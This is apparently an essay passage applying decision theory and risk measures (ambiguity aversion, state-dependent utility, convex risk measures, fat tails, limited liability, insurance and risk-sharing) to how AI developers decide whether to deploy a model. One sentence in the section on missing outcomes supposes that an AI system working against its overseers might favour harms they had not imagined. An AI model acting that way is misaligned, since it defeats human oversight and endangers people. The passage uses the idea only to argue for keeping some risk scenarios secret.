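A developer with a larger scenario set than another may know less, or it may mind its ignorance more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) say in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* that the set in the maxmin model represents "beliefs intertwined with ambiguity attitude in an inseparable way".

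*Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) calculates the probability of a good market that an ambiguity-averse fund manager would act on, under eight combinations of high and low settings. On average, a more optimistic starting belief raised this probability by 0.16, higher risk aversion raised it by 0.035, and higher ambiguity aversion lowered it by 0.447. The numbers depend on the model's settings, but someone who saw only the final probability could not tell how much of it came from the manager's belief.

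Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, try to separate the two by looking at hedging. The reverse of deployment, (−10, +500), loses 10 if all goes well and gains 500 in a catastrophe. For B the worst probability of catastrophe here is 0%, so it values the position at −10 and refuses it. Half of deployment combined with half of its reverse yields 0 in either outcome, so B is indifferent to the mixture even though it dislikes both positions separately. C values deployment at −10.4 and its reverse at +10.4, which average 0, so C gains nothing from the mixture.

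In Ghirardato and colleagues' theory, a person *unambiguously* prefers one option to another if the preference survives mixing both of them, in the same proportion, with any third option. They prove that these preferences correspond to a unique set of probabilities. One option is unambiguously preferred exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as the other's under every probability in the set. They interpret the set as the ambiguity the person perceives, and describe the person's attitude by a number a between 0 and 1:

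V(f) = a × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − a) × (highest expected utility).

A higher a means more aversion. The value of a can vary between options, but must be the same for two options that rank the probabilities in the set in the same order.

For an agent that follows the maxmin rule, a is always 1 and the set is the whole scenario set. The method therefore wrongly describes B as an extremely ambiguity-averse developer that thinks the probability could be anything from 0% to 4%, when B is sure it is 1%. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that they overestimate the ambiguity people perceive, because they treat every preference that mixing can reverse as a sign of ambiguity. Experiments have found such reversals at known odds too. An observer could correct for this with events whose probabilities everyone accepts, but the method is meant to work without assuming that such events exist.

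The method can also miss ambiguity. A developer might think the probability of catastrophe is somewhere between 0% and 8%, and give equal weight to its best and worst expected results. With only two outcomes, this always gives the same value as a probability of 4%, so the developer makes the same choices as C. Mixing never matters to it, and the method would assign it a single belief of 4%. Ghirardato and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish someone who perceives no ambiguity from someone who perceives it but does not react. They are mainly interested in ambiguity that affects behavior. That focus is reasonable for predicting choices, but it doesn't establish what a developer believes.

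Klibanoff and colleagues make the separation in a different way. In their model the agent has a probability, μ, for each possible answer to the question of which probability distribution is right, and a function, φ, that represents its attitude to not knowing:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The agent calculates the expected utility of an option under each distribution π, applies φ to each result, and averages them using μ. Suppose a developer thinks there is a three in four chance that the correct probability of catastrophe is 0% and a one in four chance that it is 4%. If φ is a straight line, the developer doesn't mind the ambiguity, and deployment is worth

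0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10.4) = 4.9,

which is what A thinks too. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as results improve, the developer dislikes the spread between +10 and −10.4. The sure sum it would accept in place of deployment then falls below 4.9, and it approaches −10.4 as the aversion becomes extreme. The developer's beliefs are the same throughout.

To measure μ and φ, an observer would need to see the agent choose between bets on which probability is right. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest thinking of these bets as being about which of several experts is best informed. It is hard to see how anyone could settle such a bet when the experts disagree about a catastrophe that has never happened.

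Economists are still working on the problem. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) starts with a model in which both perceived ambiguity and the attitude to it can change with the agent's level of utility. It then considers agents whose attitude is fixed, so any such change must come from perception. But *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) cites experiments in which people's attitudes to ambiguity varied with the size of the stakes and between gains and losses. A fixed attitude is therefore a substantial assumption, especially for decisions whose possible outcomes range from a good year's revenue to a catastrophe.

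### Why choices cannot separate C from D

D has a *state-dependent utility*, meaning the same sum is worth more or less to it depending on which outcome occurs. The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Leonard Savage about the difficulty this causes for Savage's 1954 theory, which derives people's probabilities from their choices. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) develops their example. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and she asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets.

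Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a one in two chance of surviving, but would enjoy money half as much if she died. He will bet on her survival like someone who thinks the chance is two in three. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so they give a decision theorist no sign that two in three isn't what he believes.

The error can be much larger. Baccelli also imagines a political expert who is convinced that a candidate will win, and dreads it so much that no winnings would matter to her if he won. She would never pay anything for a bet on him, so judging by her bets, she thinks he has no chance. Someone who expected money to be useless after an AI catastrophe would likewise bet as if no catastrophe could happen.

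The general argument takes one line of algebra, which Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out. If an outcome has probability p and its result has utility u, then for any other probability q above zero,

p × u = q × (p / q) × u.

We can replace the agent's probabilities with almost any others if we multiply the utilities in each outcome by p / q, where p is the outcome's old probability and q is its new one. Every option keeps the same expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices. Savage's theory gives a unique probability only if we assume that a given result has the same utility in every outcome, and no choice can confirm that assumption.

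Savage replied by describing the results more fully. Mr. Smith would receive "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than "$50". Similarly, if we wrote D's loss as 2,062.5 instead of 500, D would be a risk-neutral developer with a belief of 1% and more to lose. But an observer would already have to know that the loss was 2,062.5. Baccelli adds that Savage's theory would then require preferences about impossible options, such as one that gives Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails.

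Baccelli favors an approach by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, which adds hypothetical questions. Mr. Smith compares options that specify both the money and the result of the operation, such as having $100 after a successful operation and having $50 after a failed one, and lotteries between them with stated probabilities. Because the probabilities are given, his own beliefs don't affect his answers, which show how much money matters to him in each case. The decision theorist can then divide these utilities out of Mr. Smith's real bets to find his beliefs. The same approach would distinguish our developers, because C would answer that losing a unit is equally bad in both outcomes, and D that it is 4.125 times as bad in a catastrophe.

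Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice between his wife's survival and her death, so his answers are preferences but not choices. Baccelli argues that when the agent has no influence over the event, any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way.

AI developers can lower the probability of a catastrophe by making their models safer. Suppose C and D both had to deploy, but could first pay to make a catastrophe impossible. Deployment would then be worth a sure 10 minus the payment. C would pay up to 20.4, the difference between 10 and −10.4, and D would pay up to 20.725. C and D no longer choose identically once they can change the probability, but an observer would have to measure what they were willing to pay to within 2% to notice. The comparison also assumes that the payment is the only cost of the safety work, and that both are certain the work will succeed. Real safety research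 takes time and scarce staff, and developers may disagree about whether it works.

The problem is less severe for agents who don't maximize expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, uses health insurance as an example. People may buy it because they think an injury is likely or because an injury would be very bad for them, and if they maximize expected utility, we can't tell which from their purchases. But someone who follows the maxmin rule, and thinks the probability of injury could be anything from 0 to 1, will insure until they consider themselves equally well off injured or healthy. The amount they buy therefore shows how they value money when injured compared with when healthy. Mononen proves that choices can identify both utilities and probabilities under many such models, as long as the agent is uncertain enough about the probabilities, and calls the impossibility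 under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

Baccelli reached a similar conclusion in 2019 under somewhat different assumptions, but warned that a set of probabilities inferred from choices seems to combine beliefs with attitudes such as aversion to uncertainty. An observer could therefore learn from B's insurance purchases that B values money equally in both outcomes, and still not know whether B's probability range of 0% to 4% came from doubt or risk aversion.

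### Three tests on B and C

B and C value deployment identically, but they disagree about its reverse. C values (−10, +500) at

0.96 × (−10) + 0.04 × 500 = +10.4,

so it accepts, while B values it at −10 and refuses. C thinks the position is a cheap insurance policy, but B turns down both sides of the same bet. In practice it would be hard to find anyone who could be relied on to pay out after a catastrophe, and bets between developers have further complications.

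New evidence is a much weaker test. Suppose both developers see a result that cuts their odds of catastrophe to a tenth. B's belief falls from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 990, a probability of about 0.101%. B acts on four times that, or about 0.40%. C's belief falls from odds of 1 to 24 to odds of 1 to 240, so C acts on about 0.41%. Deployment is now worth about 7.9 to each, so both deploy. An observer who saw them change their minds together might easily conclude that they had shared a belief before the result.

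A developer whose imprecise belief ranges from 0% to 4% would be even harder to distinguish from C. The usual rule for such beliefs is to update every probability in the set separately, so the top of the range would fall to the same figure as C's. D would also still match C, because the evidence changes the odds but not the multiplier of 4.125.

Alarming evidence does more to separate B from C. If a result multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 33, B's belief would rise to 25%, and B would act as if the catastrophe were certain. C would act on a probability of about 58%. But both were already refusing to deploy, so the difference would show only if someone offered them much better terms. For example, C would accept a position that gained two units if all went well and lost one in a catastrophe, but B would refuse it.

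The best test is to offer each developer a lottery that is unconnected with AI and has known probabilities, here a 1% chance of losing 500 and a 99% chance of gaining 10. C's belief about catastrophes is irrelevant to the lottery, so C values it at 4.9 and accepts. B values it at −10.4 and refuses it, as it refuses deployment. The table shows the sure sum that each developer would consider as good as each position. It includes a risk-neutral developer that thinks the probability of catastrophe is somewhere from 0% to 4% and judges deployment by the worst case in that range.

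| Developer | Deployment | Reverse of deployment | Lottery with a known 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: believes 1%, risk-neutral | +4.9 | −4.9 | +4.9 |
| B: believes 1%, averages over the worst 25% | −10.4 | −10 | −10.4 |
| Ambiguity-averse: 0% to 4% | −10.4 | −10 | +4.9 |
| C: believes 4%, risk-neutral | −10.4 | +10.4 | +4.9 |
| D: believes 1%, counts catastrophe 4.125 times | −10.4 | +10.4 | +4.9 |

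Only the lottery separates B from the ambiguity-averse developer, and nothing in the table separates C from D.

The lottery test relies on law invariance. It shows how B treats a known 1% risk, and we have to assume that B treats a 1% risk of catastrophe the same way. But a company might gamble freely with its own money and refuse to gamble with other people's lives at the same odds.

### Where the framework confuses aversion with error

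None of these tests shows whether 1% or 4% is the better estimate, and the developers make the same choices whichever is better. If the evidence supports 1%, only C's estimate is mistaken. If it supports 4%, A, B and D are all mistaken, but B and D still make the decision that a well-informed risk-neutral developer would make, because B's caution and D's stakes happen to compensate for the error.

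The mathematics can't determine whether a choice comes from aversion, belief or stakes, because it doesn't involve evidence. Artzner and colleagues' theorem holds for any non-empty set of probabilities. A risk-neutral developer is still coherent if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% because an engineer misread a test log.

Coherence does rule out some errors. Pelessoni and Vicig explain that if an agent's prices violate a condition even weaker than coherence, someone can offer the agent a combination of positions that it will accept and that is certain to lose money. This happens because the agent's prices are inconsistent with each other. The developer that misread the log has consistent prices, so nobody could exploit it this way, even though its belief has no basis.

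The framework therefore describes a developer that dislikes risk and one that has misjudged it in the same way, as putting extra weight on the catastrophe. This makes it easy to excuse an error as prudence or dismiss a considered attitude as bad forecasting. If new evidence refuted C's 4% estimate, C could keep refusing to deploy and say that it was just being careful. A might wrongly assume that B refuses because it overestimates the danger. Similarly, a developer that deploys because it has overlooked evidence of danger may look like one that knows the danger and accepts it. Distinguishing these cases requires asking the developer for its probability and checking the evidence behind it.

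## Which axioms fail when the loss is a catastrophe

Artzner and colleagues wrote their axioms for losses that someone can pay. An AI catastrophe might kill people, take a form nobody has described, or cost far more than the responsible company owns. Monotonicity still holds in these cases, because nobody objects to preferring a deployment that turns out at least as well in every outcome. The framework's other assumptions are harder to defend, and some ways of fixing them add new reasons why developers with the same beliefs might choose differently.

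### Money and deaths

Translation invariance fails when a catastrophe kills people, because the axiom lets a sure sum of money cancel risk, and no sum compensates the dead. Adding 500 to both outcomes of our deployment, (+10, −500), leaves no possible loss, so any supervisor must then accept it. Anyone who writes a catastrophe as −500 has therefore agreed that 500 units would make up for it.

A mild form of this objection is easy to meet. Suppose money is useless after a catastrophe, so an extra payment helps B only if all goes well. B acts on a 4% chance of catastrophe, so it needs a payment m for which

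0.96 × (10 + m) = 0.04 × 500,

which is about 10.83 instead of 10.4. Each unit of cash now lowers the risk by only 0.96, which breaks the axiom. We can restore it by stating every outcome in B's own units of value instead of in money, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's model does. B still holds back, but 10.4 now measures how far deployment falls short and isn't a sum that anyone could deposit.

A harsher objection is that no payment, however large, would make deployment acceptable. Föllmer and Knispel's *Convex Risk Measures* considers what remains without the axiom of cash invariance. It keeps monotonicity and requires that a mixture of two positions be no riskier than the riskier one. Risk then becomes a score rather than an amount of money. Each maximum score that a supervisor might tolerate has its own set of acceptable positions, and the probabilities behind these sets can differ. A single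 figure such as 4% may therefore no longer describe a developer's caution.

The harsher objection is also weaker than it seems. Roofers accept a slightly higher chance of a fatal fall in return for higher pay, though hardly any of them would sell their lives. Like them, a developer decides before anyone has died, and if it treated every chance of a death as infinitely bad, it could never release anything. The comparison is imperfect, because roofers choose their risk and are paid for it, while the people a model might kill may not have agreed to the risk or received anything in return.

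### A limited release and a wide one

Suppose a developer can release its model to a tenth of its customers, for a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the loss, with the same 1% chance of catastrophe. The position is (+1, −50). Positive homogeneity requires a developer that accepts this limited release to accept the full one too. Yet it seems reasonable to accept only the limited release, since a country's hospitals might recover from a loss of 50 but not from a loss of 500.

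Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, provide the standard repair. They were thinking of traders whose holdings become harder to sell as they grow. They replace positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker axiom, *convexity*:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for any λ from 0 to 1.

Mixing two positions still can't produce more risk than the weighted average of the two, but doubling a position may now more than double its risk. Föllmer and Schied prove that when the number of outcomes is finite, a risk measure is convex in this sense if and only if it has the form

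ρ(X) = the maximum of (E_Q[−X] − α(Q)) over all distributions Q.

The new term, α(Q), is a *penalty*. Föllmer and Knispel interpret the distributions as plausible models that the user takes more or less seriously, with a higher penalty for a less credible model.

The penalty α(Q) is the largest expected loss under Q of any position in the acceptance set. In a coherent measure, it can only be zero or infinite. If an acceptable position has an expected loss of 1 under Q, then a thousand copies of it are also acceptable and have an expected loss of 1,000, and so on without limit. The distributions with a penalty of zero make up the scenario set, and an infinite penalty excludes all the others.

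Suppose a developer considers only two probabilities of catastrophe, 1% with no penalty and 4% with a penalty of 5.2. The value of a release is then the lower of its expected value at 1% and 5.2 plus its expected value at 4%.

| Share of the full release | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 4%, plus 5.2 | Value of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 4.16 | 0.49 |
| 34% | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
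| 50% | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 4.9 | −5.2 | −5.2 |

This developer would like to release to about a third of its customers and would refuse to go beyond half. It acts on a probability of 1% for small releases and 4% for large ones, although its belief never changes. An observer who assumed the developer was coherent might conclude that it had become more worried about the model between the pilot and the full launch.

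Without subadditivity, a supervisor that reviews two product launches one at a time could approve a combination that it would refuse as a whole. Here, each half of the release is barely acceptable separately, but the two halves together are worth −5.2.

The repair also makes it harder to tell attitudes apart. One of Föllmer and Schied's examples uses an exponential loss function, and its penalty is the *relative entropy* of Q, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Scaled to suit our numbers, the measure is

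ρ(X) = 200 × log E_P[e^(−X/200)],

where P is the reference probability, here 1%. A tenth of the release is then worth about 0.42, and the developer acts on a 1.3% chance of catastrophe. The full release is worth about −12.3, and the developer acts on 11.5%. But someone who trusts the 1% completely and is risk-averse in the classical sense, with an exponential utility for money, would make exactly the same choices. An observer therefore couldn't tell whether they came from the aversion to a wrong model that Föllmer and Weber describe.

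Limiting a real release seldom shrinks the gain and the loss in proportion, either. If one stolen copy of a model could do all the damage, a limited release would be closer to (+1, −500), and the chance of catastrophe would be lower because fewer people have access. B would accept that position if the chance were below about 0.05%. So a coherent developer can also accept a limited release and refuse a wide one. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners doesn't show that the company violates positive homogeneity, because choosing the users probably changed the odds as well as the scale.

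### Outcomes missing from the list

A convex measure still needs a list of everything that could happen. Artzner and colleagues assume that the supervisor has one, even if the probabilities are unknown. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody has such a list for the most advanced AI systems. They contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Many possible AI harms have never happened, and nobody has thought of them, so nobody can assign them a probability.

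More caution doesn't solve the problem of outcomes missing from the list. Expected shortfall only multiplies probabilities already in the reference distribution, and even a supervisor who judges each position by its worst outcome can consider only the outcomes listed. A developer could add an entry for "something else", but it would have little evidence about how likely or how bad that might be. Two developers could therefore share a risk attitude, agree on the probability of every outcome they had both listed, and still disagree about deployment because one had listed more outcomes.

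Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those they have not imagined. They want to move events out of the last group by writing scenarios systematically. The example they want to follow is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the hour, the amount of explosive and the wind. No such attack has happened, but the detail gives insurers something definite to estimate.

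In the AI version, an agency would write an equally detailed story. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would estimate how likely the event was over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their figures with estimates for disasters that had happened, publish the result and start on another story.

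Carpenter and colleagues calculate what an analyst misses by skipping this process. If a type of catastrophe occurs λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, and the analyst would have noticed a share π of the risk anyway, she underestimates the expected annual loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

A catastrophe that happens once a century and causes a loss of 500 units has an expected annual loss of 5 units. An analyst who notices only a fifth of the risk misses 4 of those units.

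The underwriters work separately from the writers because a vivid story can make a disaster seem likelier than it is. This helps only if the underwriters stay skeptical, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could cause an unjustified ban. The agency will also fail to imagine some outcomes, however many stories it commissions. An AI system working against its overseers might even favor harms they had not thought of, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

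Their calculations assume a risk-neutral policymaker, so they don't address how much caution is appropriate. But the process could help explain a disagreement. If two developers studied the same scenarios and their estimates moved closer together, they had probably disagreed partly because they had been considering different lists of scenarios.

### Losses without a limit

Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the expected loss is finite. Suppose deployment carries a 1% chance of losing 500, a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 50,000, and so on. Each step adds 5 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. A values deployment at +4.9 if the largest loss counted is 500, −0.11 if it is 5,000, and about −5.1 if it is 50,000. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the steps would add 5, 0.5, 0.05 and so on. The expected loss would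 then be about 5.6, and A would deploy.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed how ignorance can produce the first kind of distribution. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a distribution *fat-tailed* if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The paper's argument concerns a person who consumes 1 unit today and an uncertain amount C in the distant future. With Y for the logarithm of C, the amount the person would give up today for one more sure unit in the future is

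E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where β discounts the future and η is the person's risk aversion. The worse the future might be, the more an extra unit there is worth.

If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, E[M] is finite. But suppose the person has to estimate the spread from past observations. They must then average over many bell curves, some of them very wide, and the result is a distribution with much fatter tails, known as Student's t. As Y falls, its probability shrinks only like a power of Y, while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially. The growth wins, so

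E[M] = ∞.

Economists call this result the *dismal theorem*. No finite amount of data removes the problem, because extreme disasters are too rare for us to learn how bad they can be. The result holds for any η above zero, so the person doesn't need to be unusually cautious.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that the person should give up almost everything today to provide a little more for the future. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the expected loss becomes indefinitely large only under particular conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). The economist Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having nothing. If that value has an upper bound, E[M] is finite even with a fat tail. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can then sometimes justify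 more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

Weitzman's own paper also imposes a limit, using a figure similar to the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Weitzman's figure represents what people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilization or the natural world. It is presumably very large, and the policy conclusion depends heavily on it. Weitzman (2011) was later much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism. The replies weaken the claim that the stakes are literally infinite, but it still isn't safe to ignore the tail, because a large finite limit can dominate the calculation.

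If deploying a model had an infinite expected loss, developers A and B would both refuse to deploy it, whatever their attitudes to risk, because the average loss over the worst quarter of cases is at least as large as the average over all cases. Making the model ten times safer wouldn't change their answer, because a tenth of an infinite loss is still infinite. If holding back also had an infinite expected loss, perhaps because a more careless rival would deploy instead, neither developer could compare its options.

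A usable rule therefore needs a limit on the loss, and developers can disagree about where to put it. In the example above, two risk-neutral developers who agree about the 1% chance of losing 500 will make opposite choices if only one thinks a loss of 5,000 is possible. They could be disagreeing about a fact, namely how far an attack would spread. Or they might expect the same number of deaths but disagree about how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose almost everyone, which is a difference in stakes.

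### Whose loss the developer counts

A company already has a limit on its losses, because it can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a catastrophe would still cost 500, but the developer has only 100 and goes bankrupt. If it counts only its own money, deployment is the position (+10, −100). B still acts on a 4% chance of catastrophe, but its value is now

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = +5.6,

so it deploys. C gets the same figure and deploys too. Other people bear the remaining 400, and neither developer's calculation includes it.

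B is as risk-averse as before, and C is as pessimistic. B would hold back only if it stood to lose more than 240. A risk-neutral developer with 100 to lose would accept a chance of catastrophe up to about 9.1%, compared with 1.96% if it had to bear the whole loss. An observer who assumed that the developer counted the full loss of 500 would mistake its limited liability for boldness or for confidence in the model. In the 1999 theory, a supervisor guards against limited liability by making the trader set aside capital, a protection we lost when we let developers supervise themselves.

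Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines this and other problems that could make leading AI developers take too little care. Companies may expect a government bailout. They are racing for market share, and safety research has large upfront costs while some of its benefits go to competitors. Their founders may also be overconfident. Only overconfidence is a matter of belief, while the other problems change what a company gains or loses. Trout assumes that companies are typically risk-neutral, which leaves little room for risk attitude to explain their conduct, but this is not a finding about AI developers.

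Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance, which could make a developer pay in advance for harm to others. Suppose A owns 100 and has to insure the other 400. If the insurer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and charges only the expected cost, the premium is 4. Deployment is worth 8.9 to A before the premium and 4.9 after it, the same as when A bore the whole loss itself. If the insurer puts the chance at 4%, the premium is 16 and the value falls to −7.1. A then does not deploy because of the insurer's belief, even though A still thinks the chance is 1%.

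Insurance can also make companies careless, since someone else will pay for their mistakes. Trout argues that it reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to counteract this, for example by auditing developers, charging riskier ones more or paying for safety research. Trout proposes a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but doubts that one would appear unless the law required developers to buy this cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

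Insurance can't cover the worst outcomes. An insurer can go bankrupt too, and a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone would leave nobody to pay a claim or receive the money. A company's leaders may also care about deaths that would never appear in its accounts. Restraint is therefore more informative than deployment. If a risk-neutral developer with only 100 to lose turns down a gain of 10, it must think the chance of catastrophe is above 9.1%, care about harm to other people, or face a further loss from deploying, such as punishment by a regulator.

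## Several developers facing one shared catastrophe

The calculations so far have treated each developer in isolation. But if one developer's model caused a catastrophe, the others would suffer too. Developers might trade contracts to share the losses, or they might race to deploy first. Either can change what a developer does without changing its beliefs about the catastrophe or its attitude to risk.

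### Betting on a catastrophe

Suppose the developers can trade a contract that pays one unit if there is a catastrophe and nothing otherwise. A thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and C thinks it is 4%, so each expects to profit at the other's expense if C buys the contract from A at any price between 0.01 and 0.04 units. For example, C could pay 0.02 for a contract it values at 0.04, and A would receive 0.02 for a promise it expects to cost 0.01. Their risk measures don't limit how many contracts they would trade, because positive homogeneity makes a thousand contracts exactly a thousand times as attractive as one.

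A and B would not bet with each other. B's scenario set runs from 0% to 4%, so B would use 0% when buying and pay nothing, and use 4% when selling and ask for at least 0.04. A would not pay more than 0.01 or sell for less, so they can't agree on a price.

The mathematician Cherny, in *Equilibrium with Coherent Risk*, proves a general rule that covers both cases. Suppose several agents share out a position X among themselves in whatever way they like. The highest total value they can reach, adding up each agent's own valuation of its share, is

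the minimum of E_Q[X] over all Q that are in every agent's scenario set.

If no distribution is in every set, the total has no limit.

Each agent values its share at the worst expected result over its own set of scenarios, which can't be more than the expected result under a scenario they all share. The total of these values therefore can't be more than the expected value of X under that shared scenario. When agents start with nothing, X is zero, so none of them can gain from a bet unless another loses. A and B share the 1% scenario, which rules out a bet between them.

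When two agents' scenario sets do not overlap, the separating-boundary theorem we used to derive these sets guarantees a bet in which each agent values their own side above zero. They can then make the bet as large as they like. For A and C, the boundary is a price between 1% and 4%.

We can use this rule to test whether two developers differ in more than their risk attitudes. The scenario set for expected shortfall always contains the reference probability. More generally, if a developer's set didn't contain its own belief, the developer would value some bet at more than its expected value, which a risk-averse or risk-neutral agent never does. Two such developers who share a belief therefore both have it in their sets, so if their sets don't overlap, they must have different beliefs.

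This argument assumes that a unit of money is worth as much in a catastrophe as at any other time. Like A, D believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, but D counts each unit in a catastrophe 4.125 times, so it would pay up to 0.04 for the contract. A and D would therefore bet without limit even though they agree about the probability. Disjoint scenario sets mean that two developers have different beliefs or that they value money in a catastrophe differently.

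Two developers can have overlapping scenario sets and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that put the chance at 2% and averaged over the worst quarter of cases would have a scenario set from 0% to 8%. It would refuse to bet with A because that set includes A's estimate of 1%, but its own estimate is twice as high.

Real bets have limits because A can't promise more than it owns. A and C would also stop sooner if they became more cautious as the bet grew. If both used the exponential measure from the previous section, with its scale of 200, they would settle on about 142 contracts at a price of about 2%.

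Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games*, study traders with exponential preferences of this kind. They point out that different beliefs are enough to make a trade worthwhile, even when neither side has any risk to get rid of. They also show that when there are only a few traders, each does better by misstating its beliefs, unless no trade could improve its position. There are only a few leading AI developers, so if they traded such contracts, the prices would be weak evidence of what they believe. The absence of bets wouldn't show that they agree either, because they might just doubt that anyone would pay out.

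### Buying cover

B will not bet if it starts with no position, but it would buy protection if it planned to deploy. A is willing to sell the contract at 1%, so each contract costs B 0.01. Each is worth 0.04 to B as long as the catastrophe is still B's worse outcome.

| Contracts B buys at 1% | B's result if all goes well | B's result in a catastrophe | Weight on catastrophe | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
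| 0 | +10 | −500 | 4% | −10.4 |
| 300 | +7 | −203 | 4% | −1.4 |
| 510 | +4.9 | +4.9 | anything from 0% to 4% | +4.9 |
| 600 | +4 | +94 | 0% | +4 |

With 510 contracts, B gets 4.9 whatever happens. B stops there because any further contract would pay out only in the outcome that was then better for B. It then deploys, and it values deployment as much as A does. Its belief and its risk attitude haven't changed, but A now carries the risk.

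C could also buy 510 contracts from A and deploy, but it would keep buying because it would still think each contract was worth four times its price. The size of the order therefore distinguishes B, which wants protection against a loss, from C, which also wants to profit from a price it thinks is wrong. D would keep buying too.

The price of 1% depends on A having to compete with other sellers. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium Analysis and Computation* (Shilov, Le Cadre and Busic, 2020) studies a similar market, in which households and firms trade electricity and measure risk by expected shortfall. In one case it describes, the price of a contract equals the risk-adjusted probability of the least risk-averse trader, who in our example is A. If A were the only seller, it could charge as much as 1.9% and B would still buy, because B would be left with a sure gain of 0.31. Someone who took 1.9% to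 be A's belief would be wrong by almost a factor of two.

After the trade, A and B act on the same probability. A gives the catastrophe a weight of 1%, as before. B gets the same result in either outcome, so every probability from 0% to 4%, including 1%, is equally bad for it. Gerard, Leclere and Philpott (2017) prove in *On risk averse competitive equilibrium* that agents with coherent risk measures always end up acting on the same probabilities if they can trade a contract on every outcome and their scenario sets overlap. The contract prices then form a probability distribution that every agent regards as a worst case for its final position. The agents produce and consume what they would if they were all risk-neutral and believed that distribution.

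Any remaining difference would be an opportunity to trade. If B still acted on 4% and A on 1%, both would gain from another contract at 2%, so they wouldn't have finished trading. In such a market, a difference in risk attitude affects who holds the risk but not who deploys. If one developer deploys and another with overlapping scenarios holds back out of caution, they must have been unable to trade some part of the risk.

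### Risks that nobody can trade

Suppose that the 1% chance of catastrophe consists of a 0.5% chance of a cyberattack and a 0.5% chance that someone uses the model to make a pathogen. Either would cost B 500. A sells contracts on cyberattacks at 0.5%, but nobody sells contracts on pathogens. B can buy full cover against the cyberattack for 2.55, which leaves it with 7.45 if there is no pathogen and −502.55 if there is. B quadruples the 0.5% chance of a pathogen to 2%, so its value for deployment is

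0.98 × 7.45 − 0.02 × 502.55 = −2.75,

and it still holds back.

A and B now agree on 0.5% as the price of a contract on a cyberattack, but A acts as if the chance of a pathogen is 0.5% and B acts as if it is 2%. Cherny shows that, in general, agents who can trade only certain contracts come to agree on the expected payment from each of those contracts, while their risk-adjusted probabilities can differ in every other respect.

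When contracts are missing, the same traders can also reach more than one outcome. Gerard and colleagues construct a market with one electricity producer, one consumer and two possible states of the world. The producer's scenario set includes every probability from 1/4 to 3/4 for the first state. Without contracts on the two states, supply equals demand at three different pairs of prices. The producer does best at one pair, the consumer does best at another, and the third lies between them and is unstable. Each outcome looks like a market of risk-neutral traders with a different belief, so someone who inferred the traders' probability from the prices could get three different answers for the same traders.

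Developers also cannot insure each other against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A contract that paid out on extinction would have a price of zero, however likely anyone thought extinction was.

A and C could still bet on extinction if A paid C in advance. A might lend C 100 units, and C would repay more than that if humanity survived. A needs at least 101.01 back to make up for the 1% chance of getting nothing, and C would agree to repay as much as 104.17. But such a bet is hard to distinguish from an ordinary loan, and the interest would also depend on how impatient C was and whether A trusted C. The loan wouldn't help B either, because money can't make up for the deaths.

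Smaller catastrophes are partly uninsurable for a related reason. The catastrophe that B wants cover against would also hit A, just when A had to pay the 510 units it owed. If every developer were like B, they would gain nothing from trade. Two copies of B value a pair of deployments at −20.8 however they divide them, because neither will take on the risk for less than the other would pay to get rid of it.

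### When a rival will deploy anyway

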